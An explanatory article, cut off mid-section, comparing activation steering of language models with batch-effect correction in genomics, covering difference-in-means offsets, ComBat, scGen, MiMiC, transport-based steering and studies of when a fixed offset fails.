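# What a fixed offset to a model's activations can and cannot correct: lessons from batch correction in genomics

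## What are activation addition and batch correction?

Activation addition, also called steering, changes how a language model behaves without retraining it. While the model runs, an operator adds a fixed vector (a list of numbers) to its internal state to shift its output in a chosen direction, such as making it warmer, more cautious or more likely to mention weddings. Batch correction is a family of statistical methods in genomics that make measurements from different days, machines or laboratories comparable. The simplest form adds the same fixed vector to every sample in a batch. In both fields, the vector is usually the difference between two averages.

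Genomics researchers have used batch correction for longer than language model researchers have used activation addition, and much of the literature on batch correction describes how it can lead to wrong conclusions. Those lessons apply to language models only to the extent that the two operations are alike.

### Steering a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result from the vectors it receives, mixing in information from earlier tokens, and adds that result to them. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. An activation is the vector the model holds for one token at one layer. *Steering Language Models With Activation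 Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) reports several experiments on GPT-2-XL, a small model in which each activation has 1,600 numbers.

The recipe for steering begins with a contrast set: two groups of examples, one with the target behaviour and one without it. The operator runs both groups through the model, records the activations at a chosen layer, averages each group and subtracts one average from the other. This difference in means is the offset, v, or steering vector. When the model next runs, the operator multiplies v by a number a, the coefficient, and adds the product to the activation h at the chosen layer:

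h′ = h + a·v

The remaining layers then carry on from h′ as if nothing had happened. A negative coefficient pushes the other way.

Suppose that activations had only two coordinates, and that polite replies averaged (3, 1) and rude replies averaged (1, 1). The offset from rude to polite is then (2, 0). Adding it with a coefficient of 1 moves the rude average exactly onto the polite average, while a coefficient of 3 moves it to (7, 1), well past the polite average. The second coordinate does not change, because the two averages agree on it. The offset is the same for every activation h, so it shifts a reply that was already polite as much as a rude one. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) lists this among the method's major limitations.

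A language model can still produce sensible text after an offset is added to its activations, whereas adding numbers to a half-finished computation in most software would produce garbage. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model encodes a property such as sentiment as a direction in the space of activations, and that this direction is roughly the same whatever the text is about. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) argues that steering needs only a weak version of the hypothesis, in which the linear structure is approximate but stable enough to act on.

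Turner and colleagues made a vector from just one pair of prompts, "Love" and "Hate". They took the difference between the two prompts' activations at one layer, multiplied it by a coefficient and added it near the start of a new prompt. When that prompt opened with a statement of hatred, the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered model with a declaration of love. They made another vector from "weddings" minus a blank space. With this vector added at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL, more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, against about 2% without steering. The effect was present from the first layer, peaked at layer 6 and then declined.

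Steering worked less well on harder tasks. A later, more cautious version of *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* reports that steering reduced toxicity by 20% on a standard set of provoking prompts, compared with 29% for the best rival method. On text from the message board /pol/, steering reduced toxicity by 6% and the best rival method reduced it by 37%.

An offset computed from a single pair of prompts is noisy because the prompts always differ in more than the property of interest. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore used hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the target behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. They took the difference between the two activations at the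 answer letter, averaged it over all pairs and added the result at every token after the user's prompt. Because both prompts contain the same question, its contribution to the activations should cancel in the subtraction.

Panickssery and colleagues tried seven behaviours on two chat models, and tested every layer to find the one with the largest effect. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or modification, the larger model gave the matching answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with a coefficient of 1 and 0.45 with a coefficient of −1. The corresponding probabilities for sycophancy hardly changed, at 0.63, 0.60 and 0.56. They kept the coefficients small because large ones made open-ended text worse.

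*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that the average of the paired differences equals the difference between the two group averages. Pairing therefore doesn't change the result for a given set of examples, but it ensures that both groups contain the same questions in the same proportions, which statisticians call a balanced design.

According to the historical notes in *AxBench* (2025), Larsen and colleagues first used a difference in means for steering in 2016, on networks that generate images. Adding a "smile" direction to the internal representation of a face made the face smile. In 2022 Subramani and colleagues brought steering vectors to text, but they found each vector by optimisation, which takes more computation than subtracting one mean from another. Researchers concerned with AI safety took up the difference in means from late 2023.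 Part of its appeal is that it leaves the model's weights unchanged, so an operator can undo steering by no longer adding the vector. Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the weights, and prompting changes the input, as Ostermann and colleagues put it.

The method is still common. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), which uses it to audit models, calls difference in means the most widely used way to compute a steering vector. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses it as a causal test. It takes the average activation on items where the model's response "derailed", subtracts the average on the other items, and tests whether adding this offset at layer 40 changes the responses to new prompts. A run with a coefficient of 0 serves as the control. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) writes the same formula as above and studies which activations should go into v.

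### Batch effects and how to remove them

A gene-expression measurement records how active each gene is in a piece of tissue or a single cell by measuring the RNA copied from that gene. The result for one sample is also a long vector, with one coordinate for each of several thousand genes. Microarrays measure the RNA as a light intensity on a continuous scale, while sequencing machines count fragments of it.

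Measurements also differ from one run to the next because reagent lots, chips and technicians' habits vary, and samples age in storage. A batch effect is the systematic, non-biological difference that such factors cause between groups of measurements. Zhang, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Alternative empirical Bayes models for adjusting for batch effects in genomic studies*, give the example of The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of tumour data. Its contributors measured RNA with several kinds of microarray and several sequencing protocols, nearly always in multiple batches.

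*Adjusting for Batch Effects in DNA Methylation Microarray Data, a Lesson Learned* describes a study that compared gene expression in two ethnic groups and reported differences in more than 4,000 genes. Akey and colleagues later found that the laboratory had processed most of the European samples two years before the Asian ones, and that the resulting batch effect was the likely source of the differences.

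The standard way to think about the problem is an additive model. In the form that Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, use, the measurement of one gene in one sample is a sum of four terms:

Y = overall level + group effect + batch effect + noise

The group effect is what the study is meant to measure, such as how much a drug raises the gene's activity. The batch effect depends only on the batch, so it shifts treated and untreated samples in the same batch by the same amount. The noise has an average of zero and the same spread in every group and batch.

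Zero-centring removes the batch effect by subtracting each batch's own average from every measurement in that batch. Suppose a gene measures 10 in untreated samples and 12 in samples treated with a drug, and a second batch reads 3 too high. Ignoring noise, the values are 10 and 12 in the first batch and 13 and 15 in the second. If each batch contains as many treated samples as untreated ones, the batch averages are 11 and 14, and subtracting them leaves −1 and 1 in both batches. This removes the difference of 3 between the batches and keeps the drug's effect of 2. If most of the treated samples had been in one batch, subtraction would have removed some of the drug's effect too. Some analysts then add back the average of the whole data set to return the numbers to a familiar range, which doesn't affect comparisons between groups. The method is old and crude but still used. *MUUMI*, a software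 package for combining studies, relies on a function that Nygaard and colleagues describe as zero-centring.

ComBat, one of the most common methods for combining genomic data, allows batches to differ in spread as well as in average. Zhang and colleagues set out its model, which gives each gene in each batch a shift γ and a factor δ that scales the noise. *Site effects how-to and when*, a guide to the same problem in brain imaging, describes the correction as subtracting the shift and then dividing by the factor.

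ComBat also has a way to handle small batches. Five samples give a poor estimate of γ or δ for any one gene, but the batch has thousands of genes. ComBat treats the shifts of all the genes in a batch as coming from a common distribution and pulls each gene's estimate towards the centre of that distribution. Zhang and colleagues added two options. One corrects only the average, not the spread. The other leaves a chosen reference batch unchanged and adjusts every other batch to match it.

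### How far the two operations match

Zero-centring subtracts and steering adds, but this is a difference of bookkeeping. Suppose that an analyst wants a batch to match a reference batch instead of zero. The analyst subtracts the batch's average from each sample and adds the reference batch's average:

Y′ = Y + (reference average − batch average)

The term in brackets is a difference in means, and the formula is the steering formula with a coefficient of 1. At least one genomics tool, GeneVector, works this way. GeneVector represents genes and cells as vectors, and *Identification of transcriptional programs using dense vector representations defined by mutual information* describes its method of batch correction. The method subtracts the mean of the cells in the batch from the mean of the cells in the reference batch, then adds the difference to every cell in the batch. Steering follows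 the same steps with activations in place of cells.

The other parts of the two methods correspond as follows. These pairings are inferences, since none of the sources named so far includes them.

| Batch correction | Steering | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | Unwanted state of the model, such as rudeness | Laboratory records show which batch a sample came from; somebody has to judge which replies are rude |
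| Gene | One coordinate of an activation | Genes have names and known functions; coordinates come with neither |
| Study group | Content to keep, such as topic and facts | A study has a handful of groups; content has no such list |
| Reference batch | Baseline prompts | Steering often aims to add a behaviour, and the target is then the group that shows it |

The coefficient has no real counterpart in genomics. A coefficient of 1 moves the average of one group onto the average of the other, and an analyst who wants two batches to agree has no reason to go further. In steering, people want a visible change in behaviour and raise the coefficient until they see one. Turner and colleagues usually searched between 3 and 20, so they moved activations by several times the distance between the two prompts that defined the offset. *From Behavior to Mechanism* uses an offset of length 1, so the coefficient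 alone sets how far the activations move.

Steering also has no equivalent of ComBat's factor δ. Adding the same vector to every activation shifts them all without changing the shape or spread of their distribution, so steering is closest to the version of ComBat that corrects only the average. One steering method resembles zero-centring. Language model activations do not average to zero, so the average over any set of examples contains a large component shared by all text. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) subtracts that general average and uses the remainder as the offset.

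The most important difference is that genomics corrects finished data, while steering changes a computation that is still running. Nygaard and colleagues describe the usual genomics procedure as two separate steps, removing the batch effects and then analysing the adjusted table, which are often done by different people. The correction has no effect on the cells that were measured. In steering, every later layer takes the shifted activation as its input and may amplify the shift, dampen it or turn it into something else. The model then picks a token based on the result, and that token becomes part of the input for everything that follows. The additive model therefore describes h′ exactly at the layer where the operator adds the vector, but it doesn't predict the text the model will produce.

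### scGen, a method that belongs to both

One genomics method adds its offset inside a neural network. scGen, which Lotfollahi, Wolf and Theis published in *Nature Methods* in 2019, uses a variational autoencoder. In this network, an encoder compresses a cell's expression profile, thousands of numbers long, into a short "latent" vector, and a decoder expands that vector back into a full profile. scGen is designed to predict how a cell type will respond to a treatment when the only available data on that type come from untreated cells.

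To do so it averages the latent vectors of treated cells of other types, subtracts the average for untreated cells and keeps the difference, δ (no relation of ComBat's factor). *Adaptive resampling for improved machine learning in imbalanced single-cell datasets*, which runs scGen with a latent vector of 64 numbers, writes the prediction as:

z(treated) = z(untreated) + δ

The decoder then turns the shifted vector into a predicted expression profile. This is activation addition with a coefficient of 1, at the narrowest layer of a small network. According to *MichiGAN*, which presents a rival method, Lotfollahi and colleagues used scGen to predict how immune cells respond to a bacterial toxin and how gut cells respond to infection with *Salmonella* or a parasitic worm, and to carry responses over from one species to another. *scArchon*, a recent benchmark of such methods, still describes scGen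 by its simple linear shift.

The same trained network also removes batch effects, and *A benchmark of batch-effect correction methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data* tests how well it does so. *Clifti-GPT* describes how scGen computes the average latent vector of each shared cell type in a reference batch, then shifts cells of that type in the other batches towards it. The user must therefore label each cell's type as well as its batch, and scGen does not shift any type that occurs in only one batch. Each cell type gets its own offset, whereas ordinary steering applies one offset to everything. Software such as pertpy offers prediction and batch removal as two functions of one model, which shows how similar adding a wanted effect is to removing an unwanted one.

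scGen may not need its neural network. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, compared it with a plain shift, which adds the average response of the other cell types directly to the gene measurements. On immune cells treated with interferon, the plain shift reached an R² (a measure of fit, with 1 as the maximum) of 0.81 over the 100 most responsive genes. Adjusting the size of the shift for each cell type raised this to 0.87, which matched scGen. A fixed offset therefore predicted most of the average response, and its main error was using the same size for every cell type.

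scGen is a closer analogy to steering than zero-centring is, but it is still simpler. Its decoder processes the shifted vector, as the later layers of a language model do. Unlike a language model generating text, however, the decoder runs only once and does not take its own output as input.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of steering with batch correction, even by way of scGen. A few papers on one topic or the other come close. *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (2024) takes the sparse autoencoder, a tool from the study of language models, and uses the features it finds to steer samples towards particular biological programmes. Its purpose is to interpret gene-expression models rather than to correct batch effects.

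*The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) corrects finished data, as batch correction in genomics does. Its data are embeddings, vectors that summarise whole documents, and it erases the information about which source or language each document came from. The paper recommends this for collections that mix sources or languages. However, erasing the source did not improve retrieval for a set of English news articles from dozens of outlets, many of which had contributed only a handful. ComBat pools its estimates across genes to handle very small groups like these.

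The nearest thing to batch correction inside a running model comes from speech recognition. *How to get the best and fairest performance* (2026) computes an offset between a "standard" group of speakers and another group, and adds it to every frame of a recording as the recogniser processes it. If groups of speakers count as batches, this is effectively a batch correction. The paper averages within each speaker before averaging across speakers, so that people with many recordings do not dominate the group, a precaution that a genomics analyst would recognise. But it does not match texts between the groups, because few speech collections contain the same sentences from everyone. The difference in means may therefore reflect what the groups said as well as how they said it.

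## When is a fixed offset the right correction?

A fixed offset corrects a group of activations perfectly if every activation in the group is off by the same vector. The source group is the group that needs correcting, such as rude replies, and the target group is the group it should resemble, such as polite replies. If the activation of each rude reply needs the same vector v added to match that of its polite counterpart, adding v corrects all of them exactly.

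Operators can rarely check this, since most replies have no counterpart. Much of the theory therefore uses a weaker criterion, that the two groups should have the same distribution after the correction. A shift can meet this criterion only if the groups already have the same spread and shape, since it changes neither.

A fixed offset can make two groups match and still move individual members by the wrong amount. Suppose three rude replies lie at 0, 1 and 2 on one coordinate, and their polite counterparts lie at 12, 11 and 10, respectively. The averages are 1 and 11, so the offset is 10 and the shifted replies land on 10, 11 and 12. As a group, they match the polite replies exactly. But the reply that started at 0 should have moved by 12, and the one that started at 2 should have moved by 8.

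### The smallest change that equalises two averages

In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) worked out the smallest change that gives two groups of activations the same average. They considered every affine map, which multiplies an activation by a matrix W and then adds a vector b, so it can stretch, squash or rotate the source group as well as move it. They left the target group unchanged. They measured the size of the change by the mean squared distance between each activation and its corrected version.

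Their Proposition 4.1 gives the answer. W should be the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and b should be the target average minus the source average:

h′ = h + (μ_target − μ_source)

This offset is the difference in means with a coefficient of 1. Researchers were already steering with it because it worked, and the proposition gives a reason for doing so.

The published proof uses Lagrange multipliers, but a shorter argument leads to the same place. For any rule that equalises the averages, the mean squared distance splits into two parts:

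|μ_target − μ_source|² + average of |(W − I)(h − μ_source)|²

The left term measures the change needed to move the source average to the target average, which is the same for every such rule. The right term measures the change from rearranging the activations around their own average. A pure shift makes the right term zero, so it gives the smallest possible total. It is also the only solution, unless the source activations do not vary at all in some directions, in which case the behaviour of W in those directions makes no difference.

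Belrose and colleagues proved in 2023 that two groups have the same average activation exactly when no linear predictor can tell them apart better than a predictor that ignores the activation. A linear predictor takes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates and adds a constant. If the group averages match, every weighted sum has the same average in both groups, so no choice of weights helps the predictor.

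However, the guarantee covers only linear predictors. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so they may still respond to a difference that no weighted sum reveals. "Smallest" also refers only to distance in activation space. The theorem does not account for the fact that a short move in a direction to which later layers are sensitive can change the output more than a long move in a direction to which they are less sensitive.

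### Shifting one group or shifting everything

Proposition 4.1 describes a correction applied only to the source group. Batch correction meets this requirement because the analyst knows each sample's batch, but ordinary steering shifts the activations for polite replies as well as rude ones. Both groups move by the same vector and stay the same distance apart, so a linear predictor can separate them as easily as before. Moving all the activations in the polite direction may still be useful, but the proposition doesn't cover it.

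To follow the theorem, an operator has to guess which group each activation belongs to while the model is running. Singh and colleagues tried this on toxic language with GPT-2 large. They averaged the model's final hidden states separately over toxic comments and harmless ones. At each step of generation, they shifted the current hidden state only if it lay closer to the toxic average. For comparison, they also tried shifting every hidden state.

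They sampled 25 continuations of each non-toxic prompt and recorded the toxicity of the worst one on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.39 without steering, 0.33 with the selective shift and 0.28 when they shifted everything. Shifting everything also made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which is higher when predictions are worse, rose from 22.6 to 23.7, compared with 22.7 for the selective shift. Ignoring the theorem's restriction therefore did no great harm here, at least for a plain shift.

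### What equal averages leave behind

Now suppose that the groups differ in spread. On one coordinate, polite replies lie at 9, 10 and 11, while rude replies lie at 0, 4 and 8. The averages are 10 and 4, so the offset is 6, which moves the rude replies to 6, 10 and 14. The averages now agree, but labelling every reply more than 2 away from 10 as rude still catches two of the three rude replies and no polite ones.

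That rule is not linear, so it does not conflict with the guarantee. A simple cut-off at 12 does not conflict with it either, even though it beats chance by flagging the reply at 14 with no false alarms. The theorem applies to convex losses such as squared error, and by that measure the best straight line through these points is flat. It does not rule out a cut-off that gets slightly more than half of the cases right. The common summary that no linear classifier can beat chance is therefore a little too strong when the groups differ in spread.

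The leftover difference can matter even if nobody is trying to detect it. The shifted replies at 6 and 14 lie outside the range of polite replies, so the later layers receive values that do not normally occur together with politeness. A larger offset would not help, because it would bring the reply at 6 into the polite range but push the other two further out.

### Correcting the spread as well

The remedy is to squash the source group around its own average before moving it:

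h′ = μ_target + (σ_target / σ_source)(h − μ_source)

Here σ is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. In the example the ratio is 1/4, so the rude replies at 0, 4 and 8 move to 9, 10 and 11, where they are indistinguishable from the polite ones. If the two spreads are equal, the ratio is 1 and the formula becomes a plain shift.

ComBat's factor δ makes this kind of adjustment for one gene at a time. Not every data set needs it, so Zhang and colleagues proposed tests to help analysts choose between full ComBat and their version that corrects only the mean. The tests compare the mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided a distribution is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are) of the batches. If batches differ only in the mean, a shift is enough. If the variances differ too, the analyst has reason to use the full method. A difference in skewness or kurtosis is harder to correct, because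 shifting and rescaling leave both unchanged. An operator could run the same tests on a contrast set before deciding to steer with a fixed offset.

Correcting each coordinate separately still ignores how coordinates vary together. In one group two coordinates may rise and fall in step, while in the other they move independently. Singh and colleagues deal with this in their Proposition 4.2. It poses the same minimisation problem as before but also requires the two groups to have the same covariance matrix, which records the spread of every coordinate and the relationship between every pair. They call the solution MiMiC. It has the same form as the formula above, with a matrix in place of the ratio of spreads:

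W = Σs^(−1/2) (Σs^(1/2) Σt Σs^(1/2))^(1/2) Σs^(−1/2)

Σs and Σt are the covariance matrices of the source and target groups. With a single coordinate, W reduces to σ_target / σ_source. Singh and colleagues also prove that after this correction two activations from the same group are, on average, no closer together than two from different groups, which a plain shift does not ensure.

Estimating a covariance matrix takes more data than estimating an average. For GPT-2-XL, an average has 1,600 numbers, while a covariance matrix has about 1.3 million distinct ones. The formula also needs covariance matrices of full rank, which requires more examples than coordinates. Contrast sets for steering often contain only a few hundred pairs. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues first compressed each of Llama 2's activation vectors to 768 numbers.

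That experiment used short biographies from the web. A linear classifier had to predict a person's profession from a language model's representation of the biography, and Singh and colleagues wanted it to do equally well for men and women. They moved the representations of men's biographies towards those of women's. For each of 28 professions they measured the gap between the genders in how often the classifier recognised the profession correctly, then combined the gaps into one number (the root mean square):

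| Model | No correction | Equal averages | Equal averages and covariances |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.093 |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.085 |

For GPT-2, the plain shift produced most of the improvement. For the other two models it helped very little, and most of the improvement came from matching the covariances. None of the corrections lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 1.6 percentage points. After the full correction, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender, the share expected by chance in this data set.

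A plain shift was enough in another experiment by Singh and colleagues. They trained a classifier to judge the sentiment of tweets, half in African-American English and half in Standard American English, and varied how strongly dialect and sentiment were correlated. In the version with the strongest correlation, the gap between dialects was 0.193. A shift that equalised the averages cut it to 0.069, and equalising the covariances as well gave 0.086. Each correction lowered the classifier's accuracy from 91% to 65%. Sentiment could almost be inferred from dialect in that version, so a correction that removed one probably removed much of the other.

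Adjusting the spread is also riskier when the operator cannot tell the groups apart. In the toxicity experiment, MiMiC lowered the worst-case score from 0.39 to 0.29 when Singh and colleagues applied it only to hidden states on the toxic side. When they applied it to all hidden states, the score fell to 0.17, the best result, but perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 22.6 to 54.0. Both a plain shift and MiMiC move activations that needed no correction, but MiMiC also distorts how those activations relate to their neighbours.

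### Site information that survives ComBat

In *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much group information remains after a correction of averages and spreads. They studied BrainLM and SwiFT, two neural networks that turn a brain scan into an embedding, a vector that summarises the scan. Using scans of young people with and without ADHD, they trained classifiers to predict from the embedding which of nine sites had supplied the scan. They then applied ComBat to the embeddings and trained the classifiers again.

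Before the correction, a linear classifier (logistic regression) identified the correct site for 94% of the BrainLM embeddings. After ComBat, its accuracy was 27%, about the same as always guessing the largest site, which supplied 214 of the 760 scans (28%). ComBat had removed the site information that the linear classifier could use.

After ComBat, a nonlinear classifier's accuracy at recognising the site fell only from 90% to 64% (the classifier was a support vector machine with a curved boundary). The pattern was the same for SwiFT, where the linear classifier's accuracy dropped from 89% to 31% and the nonlinear one's from 85% to 52%. ComBat treats each coordinate separately, so the remaining information about the site was probably in how coordinates vary together, or in differences in the shape of their distributions that no shift or rescaling can remove. When Tao and colleagues used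 a simpler summary of each scan, the correlations between brain regions, the nonlinear classifier recognised the site only 35% of the time after ComBat.

Language model activations are learned representations, like these embeddings and unlike the table of correlations. If activations behave like the embeddings, a linear test will overstate how well a correction has worked. This is an inference from brain scans, though, and the amount of information left after correction may be quite different in text.

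The correction did not improve the prediction of ADHD. Tao and colleagues describe its effect as negligible, which is fair for BrainLM, but for SwiFT the accuracy of the linear classifiers fell from roughly 70% to 60%. Two of the nine sites had contributed only healthy participants, so some of the accuracy before the correction may have come from recognising the site.

### Steering as optimal transport

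Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, brought the adjustment of spread to language models as they generate text. They start from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least total effort. On a single coordinate, the best plan is to sort both groups and move the smallest source value to the smallest target value, the next smallest to the next, and so on. For groups that follow a bell curve, the best plan over all coordinates at once is MiMiC.

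Their method, Linear-AcT, sorts both sets of values on each coordinate, pairs them in order and fits a straight line to the pairs. In the earlier example it would pair 0 with 9, 4 with 10 and 8 with 11, giving a line with a slope of 1/4. Fixing the slope at 1 gives a plain shift, which they call Mean-AcT. Rodríguez and colleagues point out that several other methods, including those of Turner and colleagues and of Panickssery and colleagues, also have a slope of 1. Those methods differ mainly in how they compute the offset.

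Linear-AcT also estimates the correction one layer at a time, running the examples through the layers it has already corrected, because a change in one layer alters what the next layer receives. When the aim is to remove a behaviour, it adjusts only values within the range that the source examples covered, since the fitted line is least reliable outside that range. Rodríguez and colleagues took the same two precautions with Mean-AcT, so comparing the two methods isolates the effect of the slope.

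There was reason to expect an effect. When they compared the activations of Gemma2-2B on toxic and non-toxic sentences, the spreads differed. They then measured how often each model produced toxic text from prompts that tend to provoke it, and how often it chose the right answer on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions:

| Test | Model | No steering | Shift only (Mean-AcT) | Shift and scale (Linear-AcT) |
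|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic outputs | Gemma2-2B | 4.17% | 0.54% | 0.56% |
| Toxic outputs | Llama3-8B | 5.80% | 1.38% | 1.35% |
| Correct answers | Gemma2-2B | 21.1% | 25.1% | 26.0% |
| Correct answers | Llama3-8B | 25.5% | 32.9% | 33.2% |

The two methods tied on toxicity. On truthfulness, the shift gained four to seven percentage points, and scaling added less than one more. The side effects were also similar. Gemma2-2B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped from 53.1% to 51.6% with the shift and to 51.3% with scaling. In theory, scaling matters only when the spreads differ. They did differ here, but correcting them hardly changed the model's behavior.

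Scaling made more difference to the choice of strength. In another experiment, Rodríguez and colleagues tried to make Gemma2-2B write about seven concepts, such as football, clouds and churches. Linear-AcT worked best at a strength of about 1, the value that moves the source group all the way to the target. At that strength, a second model classified 87% of the sentences as containing the concept (the median across concepts), and higher strengths gave worse text with less of the concept in it. The plain shift worked best at about 2.5. An operator would have had to find that value by trial and error, and it was not the best value for the other tasks, where the plain shift worked best at 1.

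### Changing only what carries the concept

In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) try to replace one concept with another, such as horses with motorcycles, and disturb everything else as little as possible, instead of matching whole distributions. They measure the linear relationship between a concept and the activations by the covariance of the activations with a label that marks whether the concept is present. Their method is the affine map that makes the source concept's covariance match the target concept's while changing the activations as little as possible.

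The general solution is a matrix formula. If the two concepts are equally common in the data and the strength is 1, it simplifies to:

h′ = h + k(h)·(μ_target − μ_source)

The vector in brackets is the difference in means. The number k(h) measures how strongly the activation expresses the source concept. It equals 1 for the average source activation, which therefore moves exactly to the target average, and 0 for the average of all the data, which doesn't move. Because k(h) scales the offset for each input, the operator can apply the same rule to every input without first sorting inputs into groups. This rule needs far more data than a difference in means. Gaintseva and colleagues used 1,000 examples for each concept and 50,000 general ones to estimate the overall covariance.

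In the image generator SDXL, MidSteer and two other methods turned requested horses into motorcycles about equally well, but the other two also turned requested motorcycles into horses. When the prompt asked for a motorcycle, a score for how well the picture matched the word "motorcycle" fell from 70.7 to about 53 with either of the other methods and stayed at 70.7 with MidSteer. In Llama 2 7B Chat, Gaintseva and colleagues tried to replace toxicity with helpfulness. MidSteer lowered a toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 and left unrelated concepts such as creativity and mathematics intact. At the same nominal strength, a method labelled "vanilla steering" did not reduce toxicity, and its score for unrelated concepts fell from 8.5 to 3.1 out of 10.

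The label "vanilla" is misleading here because the method changes each activation by an amount that depends on the activation, instead of adding a fixed vector. It measures the activation's component along the steering vector and subtracts a multiple of it. A multiple of 1 erases the component and a multiple of 2 reverses it, which is why motorcycles became horses. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that these operations are optimal if the activations average to zero and have equal, uncorrelated spread in all directions, but language model activations do not average to zero. The experiments therefore show a weakness of reflecting activations, but they do not establish how much better MidSteer is than a plain shift.

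### Do individual differences agree?

All these methods use the averages and covariances of whole groups. They don't test whether the difference between the groups is the same for each input. That test requires matched pairs, which are rare in genomics because laboratories seldom measure the same sample in every batch. Contrast sets can provide such pairs for language models.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested offsets in the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behaviour or attitude. The researchers used the paired method of Panickssery and colleagues to compute an offset for each set from 250 questions. They then added the offset with a coefficient of 1 while the model answered 500 new questions, and measured how its preference between the two answers changed.

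Steering moved the average preference in the intended direction, but for about a third of the questions it moved the preference the wrong way. That share ranged from 3% in the best set to 50% in the worst.

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict how well an offset will work. One is how closely the individual differences agree in direction. They measured this by the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the average difference, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Most differences pointed roughly along the offset in the sets that responded best to steering, but they scattered in the sets that responded worst, and some were at right angles to it. This is close to a direct test of whether one vector fits every input, although it ignores the differences' lengths.

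The other predictor is how well the two groups of activations separate along the offset. Braun and colleagues projected all the activations onto the line through the two group averages, then divided the distance between the averages by the typical spread around them. The groups formed two tight clusters on this line when steering worked well, and overlapped when it worked badly. The two predictors tend to correlate, and an operator can compute both from the contrast set before steering.

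In the longer study, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the plotted groups have similar shapes along the line even when they overlap, so the condition of equal spread seems to have held fairly well. The problem was that the activation differences within individual pairs pointed in different directions. Rescaling would not fix that. Much larger contrast sets would not fix it either, because for most behaviours an offset computed from 150 pairs already points in nearly the same direction as one computed from 500.

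The longer study also used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates two groups, taking their covariance into account. Along that direction, the groups did not overlap even in a data set that responded poorly to steering. The model's activations did distinguish the two kinds of answer, but the difference in means captured that distinction poorly. These results come from one model and one question format, and the predictors are correlations across 36 data sets, so they are better suited to warning an operator against using an offset than to certifying that one will work.

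### Separable but not steerable

An offset can also fail to change the output even when the groups are cleanly separated. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained a linear classifier on the activations of Gemma-2-2B, and it recognised the concept with more than 93% accuracy at every layer. But adding the difference in means at early layers did not change the model's answers.

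Billa proposes a different test, linear accessibility. The test applies the model's final step, which turns an activation into word probabilities, to the activation at an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. It measures how often the correct next word gets the highest probability. For a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", a concept is accessible at a layer if "France" already has the highest probability there.

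The reasoning is that the final step is roughly linear, so adding an offset to the activation adds the offset's own word scores to the model's, and steering succeeds when the offset favours the right word. To test this, Billa built small sets of prompts with two possible kinds of answer and compared 24 of these sets across five models. A concept's peak accessibility across layers predicted the largest effect of steering on it, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On Llama 3.1 8B, prompts about continents had a peak accessibility of 0.70, and steering raised the probability of the target word by 0.77. Concepts involving odd and even numbers mostly scored below 0.05, and steering had little effect on them.

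Billa distinguishes three cases. If even a nonlinear probe cannot recover the answer from a layer, no steering method will work there. If only a nonlinear probe can recover it, a difference in means will miss it. If the model's final output step can recover it directly, a fixed offset should work. Whether an offset works therefore depends on the layer. In Gemma-2-2B, an offset from London to Paris at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The same procedure at layer 13, the middle of the network, had no effect.

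The correlation is strong partly because it includes concepts that had no accessibility and did not respond to steering. Without those concepts, it drops to about 0.5 on two of the smaller models but stays above 0.8 on the larger ones. The test can also fail for an individual concept. In one case, gender had an accessibility of 0.50, but steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012. Billa attributes this to a starting probability that was already about 0.4, but that does not seem high enough to explain such a small change.

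Billa's main tests also use single-word answers, and broader behaviours do not follow the same pattern. In Billa's own refusal demonstration, steering worked at the middle layer of a small Llama model. Turner and colleagues' wedding vector had its strongest effect at layer 6 of the 48 layers in GPT-2-XL. An offset added that early passes through dozens of nonlinear layers before the output, so its success cannot depend only on which words it would favour if the output were read directly from that layer.

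## When does the offset remove real signal or add a false one?

People estimate the offset from group averages, which include everything common in a group, whether or not it belongs in the correction. If sick patients make up most of one batch, part of the disease effect goes into that batch's average. If most of the warm replies in a contrast set are long, part of the effect of length goes into the warmth vector. Under an additive model, simple algebra gives the size of both errors.

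### How a batch average absorbs a disease

Nygaard and colleagues average their additive model over all the samples in one batch:

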